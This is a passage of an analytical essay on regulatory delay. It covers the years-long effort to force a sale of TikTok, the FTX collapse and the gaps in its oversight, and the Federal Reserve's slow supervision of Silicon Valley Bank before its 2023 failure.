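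Officials negotiated with ByteDance throughout 2021 and 2022 over security controls that would let it keep TikTok. They eventually decided that ByteDance's proposal would not reduce the risk enough. According to the government, ByteDance had refused to stop sending American users' data to China to train the algorithm. Officials also thought it would be difficult to monitor what TikTok's American company shared with its parent.

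The talks may have helped the government later. When the Supreme Court considered a forced sale, Justice Neil Gorsuch cited the years officials had spent exploring alternatives as a reason to accept such a drastic remedy.

In March 2023, TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, struggled to convince a House committee that the app protected its users' data, according to CBS News' *TikTok CEO faces intense questioning from House committee* (2023). The House voted 352 to 65 to force a sale on 13 March 2024. The Senate agreed, 79 to 18, on 23 April, and the bill became law the next day. The law named TikTok and ByteDance, and barred app stores and hosting companies from serving the app after 270 days unless ByteDance gave up control.

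ByteDance, TikTok and some of its users argued that the law violated the constitutional right to free speech. After an appeals court rejected their challenge, they applied to the Supreme Court on 16 December 2024. The justices heard the case on 10 January 2025 and unanimously upheld the law on 17 January, two days before the deadline, so the free-speech review did not delay the law. They found that keeping China from collecting the data of 170 million Americans was an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech. Justice Gorsuch remarked that they had had only "a fortnight" to decide.

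### Two presidents who did not enforce the law

Biden said he would not enforce the 19 January deadline because he was leaving office the next day, according to *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment* (Fitzhenry, 2025). TikTok went dark anyway, but it returned before many users noticed, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). The service stopped almost as soon as the government had a valid law, before anyone enforced it, apparently because the law threatened heavy penalties for companies that served TikTok.

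Trump had apparently turned against a ban by 2024, according to ChinaFile's *Tick Tock for TikTok* (2024). As president-elect, he asked the Supreme Court to delay it (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *TikTok v. Garland*). On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, he suspended enforcement until 5 April. Four more orders moved the date to 19 June, 17 September, 16 December and finally 23 January 2026.

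The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was making progress. Even a full extension would have ended on 19 April 2025, 278 days before the deal closed.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law. *Executive Order 14352* (Trump, 2025) also barred the Justice Department from later punishing anyone for serving TikTok during the delays. It told the attorney general to send service providers letters saying they had not broken the law, and to oppose any attempt by states or private parties to enforce it. Congress had passed the law by large majorities and the Supreme Court had upheld it, but the president could still suspend it in practice.

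### Where the 1,995 days went

| Period | Main cause of delay | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August to 27 September 2020 | Notice period and a proposed deal | 52 |
| 27 September 2020 to 19 February 2021 | Gap in the statute | 145 |
| 19 February 2021 to the end of 2022 | Change of administration and security talks | about 680 |
| End of 2022 to 24 April 2024 | Stalled talks, then legislation | about 480 |
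| 24 April 2024 to 19 January 2025 | The law's own grace period | 270 |
| 19 January 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Presidential choice, while negotiating the sale | 368 |

The causes overlap, so the days could reasonably be divided differently. The gap in the statute lasted until Congress passed the new law, so it could account for 1,305 days. But Biden's administration spent much of that time seeking an agreement that would have let ByteDance keep TikTok, and it never enforced the existing order to sell. The last row also includes some time that the investors and ByteDance needed to agree on terms. India had banned TikTok nationwide before Trump's first order, so democracies can act faster than the United States did when their laws and leaders allow it.

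The table has no separate row for users' opposition. Users who sued in Pennsylvania won a court order blocking the November part of the ban 38 days before Nichols blocked it, but he was already due to hear arguments about it on 4 November, so their lawsuit may have gained TikTok no extra time. TikTok's popularity had a much larger effect than the lawsuit.

### Popularity as a shield

TikTok's size strengthened the legal case against banning it. In 2020, more than 100 million Americans used the app, at least 50 million of them daily. The government told the Pennsylvania court that any effect on their communication was incidental. The judge there replied that cutting off that many people was "in no way tangential". Nichols noted that TikTok had been gaining 424,000 American users a day, and that it could not win those users back if the ban later proved unlawful.

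The delay also made TikTok harder to ban, because by 2025 it had about 170 million American users. That September, Trump approved the sale in an order whose title began "Saving TikTok". He cited the 170 million users, the creators who earned a living on the app and the businesses that advertised there.

But TikTok's popularity also made the threat more serious. The Supreme Court upheld the law partly because the app collected data on so many people, and hundreds of legislators voted for a sale even though their constituents used the app. Popularity seems to have protected TikTok most when one person could decide to spare it.

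### What the sale changed

A new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, now moderates content and protects data in the United States. The software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX hold 15% each, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok closes deal to form new American entity, dodging US shutdown*. When the parties signed the deal, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that affiliates of existing ByteDance investors would hold nearly a third.

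Under Trump's order, the joint venture controls the algorithm and must store sensitive American data with an American cloud company. American security partners must monitor software updates and retrain any algorithm that uses the data. If everyone complies, these terms would substantially reduce both dangers that Trump named in 2020.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether that is happening. ByteDance has disclosed few details of the deal, according to *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* (Rozen, 2026). The 2024 law forbids any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm, and Trump determined that the deal met this test. But only parts of the American business changed hands, according to *TikTok Completes Spinoff to Operate in US* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Chew still runs TikTok worldwide and sits on the joint venture's board.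 The joint venture's chief executive and security chief both came from TikTok.

Some lawmakers say China might still be able to manipulate what Americans see, according to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026). TikTok withdrew from an earlier session with a House committee and is due to answer the committee's questions on 15 December 2026.

Other critics doubt that there was ever a danger. In *Stories about*, on the blog Techdirt, Masnick, Bode and Gellis point out that ByteDance still owns a large stake and that users kept the same app. The threat may still have been real, because an app can look the same to users after different people take control of its data. But it is fair to ask how urgent officials thought the danger was.

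### Did officials think harm was imminent?

Their conduct suggests that most did not. In September 2020, the Commerce Department said the risk could not be mitigated but gave hosting companies almost eight weeks to stop serving the app. The government took 13 days to appeal the Pennsylvania injunction. Congress later allowed nine months for a sale, and Trump postponed enforcement five times. As with bad mortgages before 2008, no deadline forced them to act.

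Some officials may have been more worried than this suggests. In 2020, the Commerce Department started with the app-store ban because it expected the ban to reduce the risk most, but the courts blocked the ban. We cannot tell how much faster officials would have moved without the legal obstacles. But by January 2025, they had a valid law and had seen the service stop within hours, so the delay after that was largely a choice.

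The 1,995 days are a poor estimate of how long the United States would need to stop a company that was visibly seizing power, because officials would have a much stronger reason to hurry than they did with TikTok.

The 2020 injunctions are more worrying because urgency might not have prevented them. Nichols gave weight to the president's judgment on national security, but held that the government suffers no harm from an injunction that merely ends an unlawful practice. By that reasoning, better evidence of danger would not have given Trump a power that Congress had withheld. TikTok won its first injunction nine days after it sued, and Congress took another three and a half years to pass a law that provided the missing authority.

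## FTX: a company no single US regulator supervised

FTX ran an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrencies, digital tokens that people trade without a bank. It stopped letting customers withdraw their money on 8 November 2022, six days after a news article questioned the finances of its sister trading firm, Alameda Research. FTX had been the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, and its customers lost about $8 billion, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026). In the TikTok case, American officials identified a danger but then found that they lacked the power to act on it. In FTX's case, several American agencies dealt with the company during 2022, but none supervised the offshore exchange that held most of the customers' money.

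### How customers' deposits reached Alameda

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded Alameda in 2017 and FTX in 2019, and controlled both. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees American markets in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Its lawsuit, *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022), describes two ways Alameda got customers' money. These were allegations at the time, but a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding customers in essentially these ways.

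FTX initially had no bank accounts that could accept deposits, so it told customers to wire dollars to accounts that belonged to Alameda. Alameda's staff then credited the amount by hand in FTX's ledger. A customer who sent $1,000 saw $1,000 on the website, while the cash stayed with Alameda, mixed with Alameda's own money. FTX opened its own accounts by about August 2020 but never moved the earlier deposits into them.

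The second was a set of exceptions in FTX's software. FTX let customers trade with borrowed money and automatically sold their holdings if their collateral fell below a set level. This trigger was much like Friedman's automatic rules, and FTX promoted it to federal regulators as a way to limit risk. On Bankman-Fried's instructions, FTX's programmers exempted Alameda. They also let Alameda's balance fall below zero, and FTX raised its borrowing limit to tens of billions of dollars. *Annotated*, White's commentary on Bankman-Fried's account of the collapse, gives the limit as $65 billion.

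Alameda also borrowed from outside lenders, and much of its collateral was FTT, a token FTX had created that gave holders a discount on trading fees. Alameda had apparently paid nothing for its FTT but valued it at the full market price. If a firm holds 100 million of its own tokens and a few thousand trade each day at $20, it can claim to own $2 billion, although trying to sell even a tenth of them might drive the price down to almost nothing. According to the SEC's complaint, Alameda also bought FTT to raise its price, which let it borrow more.

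Crypto prices crashed in May 2022, and Alameda's lenders demanded billions of dollars back. Alameda repaid them with FTX customers' money. By mid-2022, Alameda owed FTX about $8 billion, more than FTX had earned in its history. FTX executives moved the debt to an account that did not carry Alameda's name. Bankman-Fried told one of them that he was not worried, because Alameda's FTT covered the debt.

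### What American officials knew before November 2022

Bankman-Fried sought out regulators. In October 2021, FTX US, the company's separate exchange for Americans, bought a small derivatives company registered with the CFTC. It then asked the CFTC for permission to directly handle trades that customers made with borrowed money, relying on automatic selling to control the risk. Rostin Behnam, the CFTC's chairman, told senators after the collapse that he and his staff had met Bankman-Fried's team ten times in 14 months about this request. The CFTC had no routine authority to inspect the offshore exchange, where the code exempted Alameda from automatic selling.

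On 9 February 2022, Bankman-Fried told a Senate committee that "FTX segregates customer assets from its own assets across our platforms". In March, he met SEC chairman Gary Gensler to discuss a possible trading platform. The SEC was questioning other crypto companies at the time, and eight members of Congress wrote to Gensler that month to object.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, objected to a false claim by Brett Harrison, the president of FTX US. He had written on Twitter that employers' direct deposits went into FDIC-insured accounts in users' names (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2022). On 18 August, the FDIC sent FTX US a letter, *Potential Violations of Section 18(a)(4) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2022), demanding that the company immediately remove any such claim. Harrison soon deleted the post. The FDIC could get quick results because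 a statute specifically forbids false claims about its insurance.

Texas's securities regulator disclosed in a court filing of 14 October that it was investigating whether FTX, the offshore exchange, had offered Texans unregistered securities through accounts that paid interest, according to The Texas Tribune (2022). Its head of enforcement, Joe Rotunda, also alleged that FTX's software did not appear to steer Americans to FTX US, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Texas regulators are investigating FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried for possible securities violations*. If he was right, the offshore exchange was doing business in the United States without an American supervisor.

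Neither document counts as the first warning, because neither concerned missing deposits or the reliance on FTT. Reading the FDIC's letter as a sign of an $8 billion shortfall would be hindsight, especially since the FDIC sent similar letters to several other companies. But each agency had a reason to doubt what FTX told its customers, and none was responsible for combining those doubts.

### Nine days from the article to bankruptcy

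The first warning came from a journalist. On 2 November 2022, CoinDesk's *Divisions in Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Blur* described a leaked balance sheet on which Alameda had $14.6 billion of assets. These included $3.66 billion of FTT and another $2.16 billion of "FTT collateral", according to The Block's *Binance to sell FTX token holdings* (2022), so FTT made up

(3.66 + 2.16) / 14.6 ≈ 40%

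of the total. Without it, Alameda would have had $8.8 billion of assets against $8 billion of liabilities, and it also held large amounts of other tokens that were hard to sell.

CoinDesk acknowledged that the document might cover only part of Alameda, and Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, said it left out more than $10 billion. CoinDesk did not claim that customers' money was missing. The article counts because it was public and identified the worthless collateral FTX was relying on.

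On 6 November, the head of the rival exchange Binance said the company would sell its FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw, and Bankman-Fried told staff that about $6 billion had left in 72 hours. On 8 November, FTX paused withdrawals, FTT fell by 72% and Binance signed a non-binding letter of intent to buy FTX, according to KPMG (2022). Binance dropped the plan the next day.

| Date | Event | Days after the article |
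|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2022 | CoinDesk publishes its article | 0 |
| 6 November 2022 | Binance announces that it will sell its FTT | 4 |
| 8 November 2022 | FTX halts withdrawals | 6 |
| 10 November 2022 | The Bahamas freezes the assets of FTX's local unit; Japan suspends FTX Japan's business | 8 |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy | 9 |
| 12 December 2022 | Bahamian police arrest Bankman-Fried | 40 |
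| 13 December 2022 | The SEC and CFTC sue | 41 |
| 2 November 2023 | A jury convicts Bankman-Fried | 365 |
| 28 March 2024 | A judge sentences him to 25 years in prison | 512 |
| 12 June 2026 | An appeals court upholds the conviction | 1,318 |

The Bahamas acted very quickly compared with the earlier cases. On 9 November, an FTX executive told the country's securities commission that customers' money had gone to Alameda, and the commission froze FTX's assets the next day. If the commission first recognized the problem during that conversation, the recognition lag was seven days and the decision lag was one day. The freeze still came two days after FTX had stopped paying customers.

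Even an order on 3 November could not have recovered most of the money, because Alameda had spent it months earlier. It would only have spread the loss more fairly among customers, since those who withdrew before 8 November got everything back at the expense of those who waited.

The freeze was also incomplete. Within a day of the bankruptcy filing, a thief took more than $400 million in tokens from FTX. Anyone who has the secret keys to a digital wallet can empty it, whatever a court or regulator has ordered. On 12 November, the Bahamian commission had tokens from the local unit moved to a wallet it controlled, which protected them more reliably than the freeze order did.

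### How gaps in jurisdiction hid the problem

FTX's main company was incorporated in Antigua and Barbuda and ran the exchange with a subsidiary in the Bahamas. Neither had ever registered with the CFTC, although key staff and some of the bank accounts that received customers' deposits were in the United States. An American regulator could have sued FTX for fraud, but it first needed a reason to suspect fraud. It had no right to send in examiners the way the Federal Reserve does at a bank.

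American agencies also disagreed about who should supervise crypto exchanges. Gensler argued that most tokens were securities, which would put exchanges that traded them under the SEC. The CFTC regarded bitcoin and several other large tokens as commodities, like wheat or gold. It can punish fraud in commodity markets, but it routinely supervises only derivatives, not direct purchases. When it announced its lawsuit, the CFTC (2022) said markets in digital commodities lacked basic protections.

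These gaps barely lengthened the recognition lag in the table. They mattered more before the first warning, when the fraud ran for three and a half years without an examiner who might have noticed it. An examiner could have done a simple check by adding up the dollars that FTX's ledger recorded as belonging to customers and asking to see the bank accounts that held them.

FTX's registered American unit, a derivatives company it bought in 2021, supports this explanation. According to the CFTC's complaint, the unit kept separate bank accounts and apparently accounted for customers' money properly throughout. Bankman-Fried controlled it too, but a regulator could inspect its books. The comparison is imperfect because the unit was small and he may have had no need to take its customers' money.

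Gaps in jurisdiction alone don't explain why regulators missed the problems at FTX, because the Bahamian securities commission had authority over at least part of the exchange. It had registered FTX's local unit in 2021, and in August of that year the unit had a written policy that customers' assets must stay separate from its own. The commission learned that FTX was not following the policy only when an insider admitted it. Like Enron's promise to value its contracts objectively, the policy did very little because nobody independently checked that the company was following it.

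### Japan's rules on customers' assets

Japan had already been through a similar failure. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that was then the world's largest, collapsed in 2014 after losing hundreds of thousands of its customers' bitcoins. Japan began requiring exchanges to register in 2017. After further thefts, it tightened the rules in 2020, requiring exchanges to place customers' cash in a trust and keep at least 95% of their tokens in wallets not connected to the internet.

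FTX entered Japan in 2022 by buying Liquid, an exchange that already operated under these rules. On 10 November, Japan's Financial Services Agency ordered the exchange, by then renamed FTX Japan, to suspend business and keep its assets in the country. The agency acted on the same day as the Bahamian freeze, but in Japan the customers' assets were still there.

FTX Japan reopened withdrawals on 21 February 2023, 105 days after FTX had halted them. Customers of the main exchange got their first payments under the bankruptcy plan on 18 February 2025, 833 days after the halt. FTX had owned the Japanese business for only a few months, so its previous owners may deserve part of the credit. Even so, Japan's rules had limited the damage in advance, which made *H* much longer, so the Japanese regulator did not need to be faster than the Bahamian one.

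### A quick prosecution that came too late

Police arrested Bankman-Fried 31 days after the bankruptcy, and a jury convicted him exactly a year after CoinDesk's article. A jury did not convict Enron's Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling until May 2006, almost four and a half years after the company failed.

One reason was that insiders cooperated. Ellison and FTX's former chief technology officer, Gary Wang, pleaded guilty in December 2022 and testified at the trial. The Bahamas also arrested Bankman-Fried at the request of the United States, and he agreed to extradition. The offence was also fairly simple to prove, whereas prosecutors at Enron had to explain years of complicated accounting to a jury. The appeals court held that Bankman-Fried had defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money to Alameda, even if he sincerely meant to return it, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's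 appeal denied by federal court* (2026). Prosecutors therefore did not have to show that he intended anyone to lose money.

But the conviction did not restore what customers had lost. At the sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, and gave Bankman-Fried no credit for money that victims might recover. The bankruptcy administrators later recovered enough to offer most customers about 119% of what their accounts had been worth on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. A customer who had held one bitcoin was therefore due roughly $20,000, when a bitcoin cost about $95,000.

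Bankman-Fried may not serve his full prison sentence. He applied for a presidential pardon the week he lost his appeal, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). Prosecution may still deter other executives, but it could hardly deter people who expected to control the courts or the pardon power by the time anyone charged them.

### The laws that followed

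The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law 240 days after Enron's bankruptcy. Four years after FTX's bankruptcy, Congress had passed one major crypto law, the GENIUS Act of July 2025. That law regulates stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. FTX failed because of a different problem, an exchange's misuse of deposits.

The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act would address it more directly. The bill would divide authority over digital assets between the SEC and the CFTC, create a registration system for exchanges and set rules for keeping customers' assets separate, according to Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*. The House passed it in July 2025, but it failed to advance in the Senate on 15 September 2026. The vote was 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed, with all Democrats and four Republicans opposed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance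 Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

The bill will expire on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first. In mid-November, Daodu (2026) wrote in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* that passage by then was unlikely and that Democrats would probably revise the bill after taking control of both chambers. Banks and exchanges have turned to the SEC and CFTC for rules instead, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026). The agencies can settle some of the dispute between themselves, but only Congress can give the CFTC the power to routinely supervise exchanges where customers buy tokens directly.

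## Silicon Valley Bank: years of findings and a two-day run

Unlike FTX's main exchange, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had American examiners. A team of about 20 Federal Reserve supervisors had written to it repeatedly about its weaknesses. When SVB failed on 10 March 2023, after a two-day run by depositors, it still had 31 open supervisory findings, which are problems that examiners have formally told a bank to fix. The supervisors had spent more than seven months drafting an agreement to make it fix the most serious ones.

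### How rising interest rates weakened the bank

SVB's customers were mostly technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that invest in them. They had a lot of cash in 2020 and 2021, and SVB's assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. The bank put much of the money into long-term Treasury bonds and government-backed mortgage securities. Both are very unlikely to default, but they lose value when interest rates rise.

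Take an invented ten-year bond that costs $100 and pays $1.50 a year. If new bonds start paying 4%, buyers will offer only

1.5/1.04 + 1.5/1.04² + … + 101.5/1.04¹⁰ ≈ $80

for the old one. A one-year bond with the same interest would fall only to about $98. A bank that keeps the ten-year bond will still get its $100 back at the end, so accounting rules let it ignore the fall in price if it intends to hold the bond to maturity. The loss is "unrealised" until the bank has to sell.

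By March 2022, bonds that SVB planned to hold to maturity made up about 46% of its assets. Interest rates rose from 0.25% that month to 4.5% in December, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

Unrealised losses become dangerous when depositors want their money back. Suppose a bank has $100 million of deposits and $10 million of its owners' capital, and has put all $110 million into bonds that are now worth 20% less. It can raise $88 million by selling everything. If all the depositors withdraw, those who take out the first $88 million get paid in full and the rest get nothing. A depositor who expects others to withdraw should therefore withdraw first, even if the bank could have survived had everyone stayed.

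Deposit insurance removes this incentive, but only up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. More than 94% of the money deposited at SVB was uninsured.

### What the examiners found

In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. Staff who had not supervised SVB wrote it in less than seven weeks. They acknowledged having the benefit of hindsight, but they released the examiners' original letters, so the dates come from records made at the time.

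Examiners grade banks from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), both overall and on subjects such as management and liquidity (the ability to pay out cash on demand). The table draws on Barr's review for the Federal Reserve, including the chapter *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March 2019 | A ratings letter mentions weaknesses in SVB's handling of liquidity and interest-rate risk, but rates its management satisfactory |
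| 3 May 2021 | Examiners again rate management satisfactory, and liquidity strong |
| 2 November 2021 | A new team issues six findings on liquidity |
| 31 May 2022 | Three findings describe the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit as inadequate |
| 17 August 2022 | Examiners downgrade SVB for the first time since at least 2017 |
| 15 November 2022 | A finding calls SVB's interest-rate models unreliable |
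| 14 February 2023 | Staff tell the Federal Reserve Board that SVB has "significant safety and soundness risks" |
| 10 March 2023 | SVB fails with the enforcement agreement still in draft |

The first warning dates from March 2019. Besides the ratings letter, a joint federal and state examination report that month noted that SVB's funding was concentrated and could become volatile at short notice. Supervisors recognised the problem on 2 November 2021, when they marked two of their six liquidity findings as requiring immediate attention, a recognition lag of 972 days. Another 493 days passed before the bank closed, and no authority issued a binding order about these weaknesses in that time. One could reasonably count from November 2021 instead, because SVB was much smaller in 2019 and interest rates were not yet a threat. That would remove the recognition lag but not change the 493 days between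 recognition and closure.

Some of that time passed because a new team of examiners did not want to reverse a recent rating. In November 2021 the team found basic faults at SVB, which other examiners had rated highly six months before. Staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington let the team postpone the annual rating until August 2022 to gather more support for a downgrade. SVB was also still making good profits, which supervisors treated as partly offsetting its weak controls.

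The San Francisco Fed had the authority to change SVB's ratings, but in practice it sought agreement from Board staff first. For a bank of SVB's size, it also needed their approval for any enforcement action. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review describes this approach as "too deliberative" and reliant on accumulating evidence "in a consensus-driven environment". The draft enforcement agreement is dated 10 March 2023, the day SVB failed. It was a memorandum of understanding, an informal measure in which a bank promises to correct its problems.

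Supervisors recognised that SVB was badly run well before they saw that it might fail. Of the 31 findings listed in the Federal Reserve's chapter on supervision, 13 concerned computer systems and data security, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. Examiners had noticed problems with interest-rate risk in 2020 and 2021 but raised them only as advice. *JRN Testimony re SVB Supervision* (2023), given to a House committee, compared this style of supervision to management consulting and argued that examiners should concentrate on the core financial risks. The inspector general similarly concluded that examiners should have looked much more closely at how rising rates were affecting the bonds.

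SVB's managers also made the bank's internal risk tests easier to pass. The bank had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, it responded to a breach by changing its assumptions about how long depositors would stay. From July 2022, it repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a loss of funding, and its managers switched to less demanding assumptions. The failures broke a Federal Reserve regulation, but supervisors accepted that the shortfall was merely "operational".

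The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also blamed the Federal Reserve's procedures, which gave examiners no specific guidance on when to recommend enforcement. GAO found that this could have delayed stronger action (regreport.info, 2024). According to Banking Dive, the Federal Reserve also had no enforceable rules on governance and risk management, the subjects of the May 2022 findings, although a statute allowed it to write such rules.

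By late 2022, any visible restraint on SVB also carried some risk of starting a run. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank. Senior officials considered removing him from the board when they discussed the downgrade, but decided against it partly because the removal might have signalled to the market that SVB was in trouble, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023). In November 2021, before rates rose, SVB could have sold bonds or raised capital far more cheaply, but the evidence against it was also weaker then.

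### Two days in March

On Wednesday 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of new capital. Customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion on Thursday, a quarter of the bank's deposits and almost three times its capital. They were requesting another $100 billion for Friday. California's bank regulator closed SVB that morning and put the FDIC in charge.

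The withdrawals on those two days would have taken about 85% of all deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008, and Wachovia lost about $10 billion over eight. SVB had not tested in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve, and it did not have the necessary collateral in place. Barr's team thought better preparation probably would not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

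Barr's team also thought that social media had fuelled the run. According to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026), a later analysis by the consultancy Charles River Associates found no evidence for this, and 96% of the social media activity about the run came after the failure had become inevitable. SVB's depositors belonged to a small network of investors and the companies they funded, and could have warned one another by telephone or private message. Officials who monitored only public posts would have learned of the run too late.

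On Sunday 12 March, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC guaranteed every deposit at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. The law allowed this only if the FDIC and the Federal Reserve judged that the failures threatened the wider economy and the Treasury secretary agreed. All three made that judgment within four days of SVB's announcement. As in 2008, it helped that they had a deadline and that nobody wanted to resist.

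The guarantee probably worked. Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed the following week and stabilised the week after, though GAO noted that nobody can know what would have happened without it. GAO also warned that depositors who expect a rescue have less reason to choose a careful bank. In May 2023, the FDIC estimated that SVB's failure would cost the insurance fund $16.1 billion.

### Why the automatic rule did not fire

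Banks are subject to a rule of the kind Friedman recommended, called prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Congress created it in 1991, after supervisors had let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the 1980s. One of its measures of capital is the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets.

| Leverage ratio | Category | Main consequence |
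|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | Well capitalised | None |
| 4% to 5% | Adequately capitalised | Limits on some kinds of funding |
| Below 4% | Undercapitalised | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and restrict its growth |
| Below 3% | Significantly undercapitalised | Regulators must take stronger measures, such as forcing the bank to raise capital |
| Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Critically undercapitalised | Regulators must normally take over the bank within 90 days |

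SVB never came close to 4%, because the rules let it leave unrealised losses out of its capital. At the end of 2022, SVB reported equity of $15.5 billion. That figure was already net of losses on the bonds it was prepared to sell, but regulators allowed a bank of its size to add those losses back, which was worth about $1.9 billion. With $212 billion of assets, the ratio was roughly

(15.5 + 1.9) / 212 ≈ 8.2%.

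The estimate is rough because it combines figures for the bank and its parent company. Before 2019, the rules would have made a company like SVB count losses on bonds it was prepared to sell. The ratio would have been 15.5 / 212, or about 7.3%, still far above any trigger. But most of the losses were on bonds that SVB planned to hold to maturity. According to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026), unrealised losses on the whole portfolio exceeded the bank's capital, so counting all of them would have pushed the ratio below zero.

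On these figures, losses of about $9.3 billion would have taken SVB below 4%. A rule that counted every unrealised loss would therefore have been triggered some time before the losses exceeded the bank's capital. It would also raise false alarms. When rates rise, a bank whose depositors accept low interest and stay put earns more from new lending, which offsets some of the loss on its old bonds. SVB could not count on that, because its depositors had large, uninsured balances that they could withdraw at once.

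Capital is also a late signal, since it falls only after something has gone wrong. regreport.info's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023) quotes GAO's finding that regulators had considered triggers based on other measures but never added them. Asset growth is an obvious candidate for such a trigger. SVB's assets grew by 198% from 2019 to 2021, against a median of 33% at 19 similar banks, according to GAO figures relayed by beSpacific. But anyone choosing a threshold today already knows which banks failed, and a growth trigger would also catch some sound ones.

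In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress required the Federal Reserve to write rules for intervening in large firms before their finances deteriorated. In November 2024, GAO reported that the Fed had still not carried out parts of this requirement, according to regreport.info's *Weaknesses in process for escalating supervisory concerns need to be addressed* (2024). Fed officials replied that other rules achieved much of what the law intended.

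### Weaker rules, cautious supervisors or bad managers

SVB's managers ran the bank badly. They removed protection against rising interest rates while rates were rising, and their pay depended on short-term profits. But supervisors are there to catch bad management, so it cannot explain why they were slow.

Barr's team partly blamed weaker rules. In 2018, Congress relaxed the Dodd-Frank Act's requirements for medium-sized banks, and the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its stricter supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. This delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. SVB crossed the new threshold in 2021, but because of long transition periods, its first official stress test was not due until 2024. The older rules would also have required SVB to hold more assets that it could quickly turn into cash, and in December 2022 it would have been about 9%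 short of that requirement. Barr's team conceded that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure.

They also blamed a change of attitude under Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles. Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no written policy required it. In 2021, for instance, they told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Staff had an obvious reason to blame their superiors after the failure, but the abandoned agreement is stronger evidence than their general accounts of pressure.

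The inspector general was tougher on the supervisors. The law firm Davis Polk pointed out that the inspector general blamed the relaxed rules only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion of assets, and did not blame Quarles's approach.

Michelle Bowman, who now holds the post that Barr and Quarles held, argued within weeks that the bank failures were not an indictment of bank regulation as a whole (Lang, 2023, *Fed's Bowman says bank failures not indictment of broader regulatory regime*). In March 2026, she announced an outside review, which the consultancy Starling is carrying out. In its first findings, in September, Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022, and that neither the 2018 law nor Quarles had caused the delay in acting. It blamed a long-standing culture in which examiners felt personally safer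 doing nothing than acting and being wrong. Its second interim review, in November, found that staff had taken substantial action, but that divided authority between Washington and the regional Reserve Banks had made it ineffective (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*).

The Federal Reserve did not release the full report behind the September findings, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called them an attempt to rewrite history to justify deregulation. Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, also blamed the Board's own decisions. Barr favoured stricter rules before he led the first review, so neither review came from a disinterested party. Bowman's best argument for clearing Quarles is that he left the post in October 2021, before the worst of the deterioration, but habits that staff learned under him could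 easily have persisted after he left.

Weaker rules explain much of the delay before 2021, when SVB's assets doubled from about $50 billion to more than $100 billion while a team of about eight supervised the bank. They explain much less of the 493 days after November 2021. By then the larger team had put the main liquidity problems in writing, but it lacked the willingness, or the clear authority, to force the bank to act. Starling's account of cautious staff and Barr's account of a higher standard of proof describe much the same behaviour and differ mainly over who encouraged it.

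### Bank supervision in 2025 and 2026

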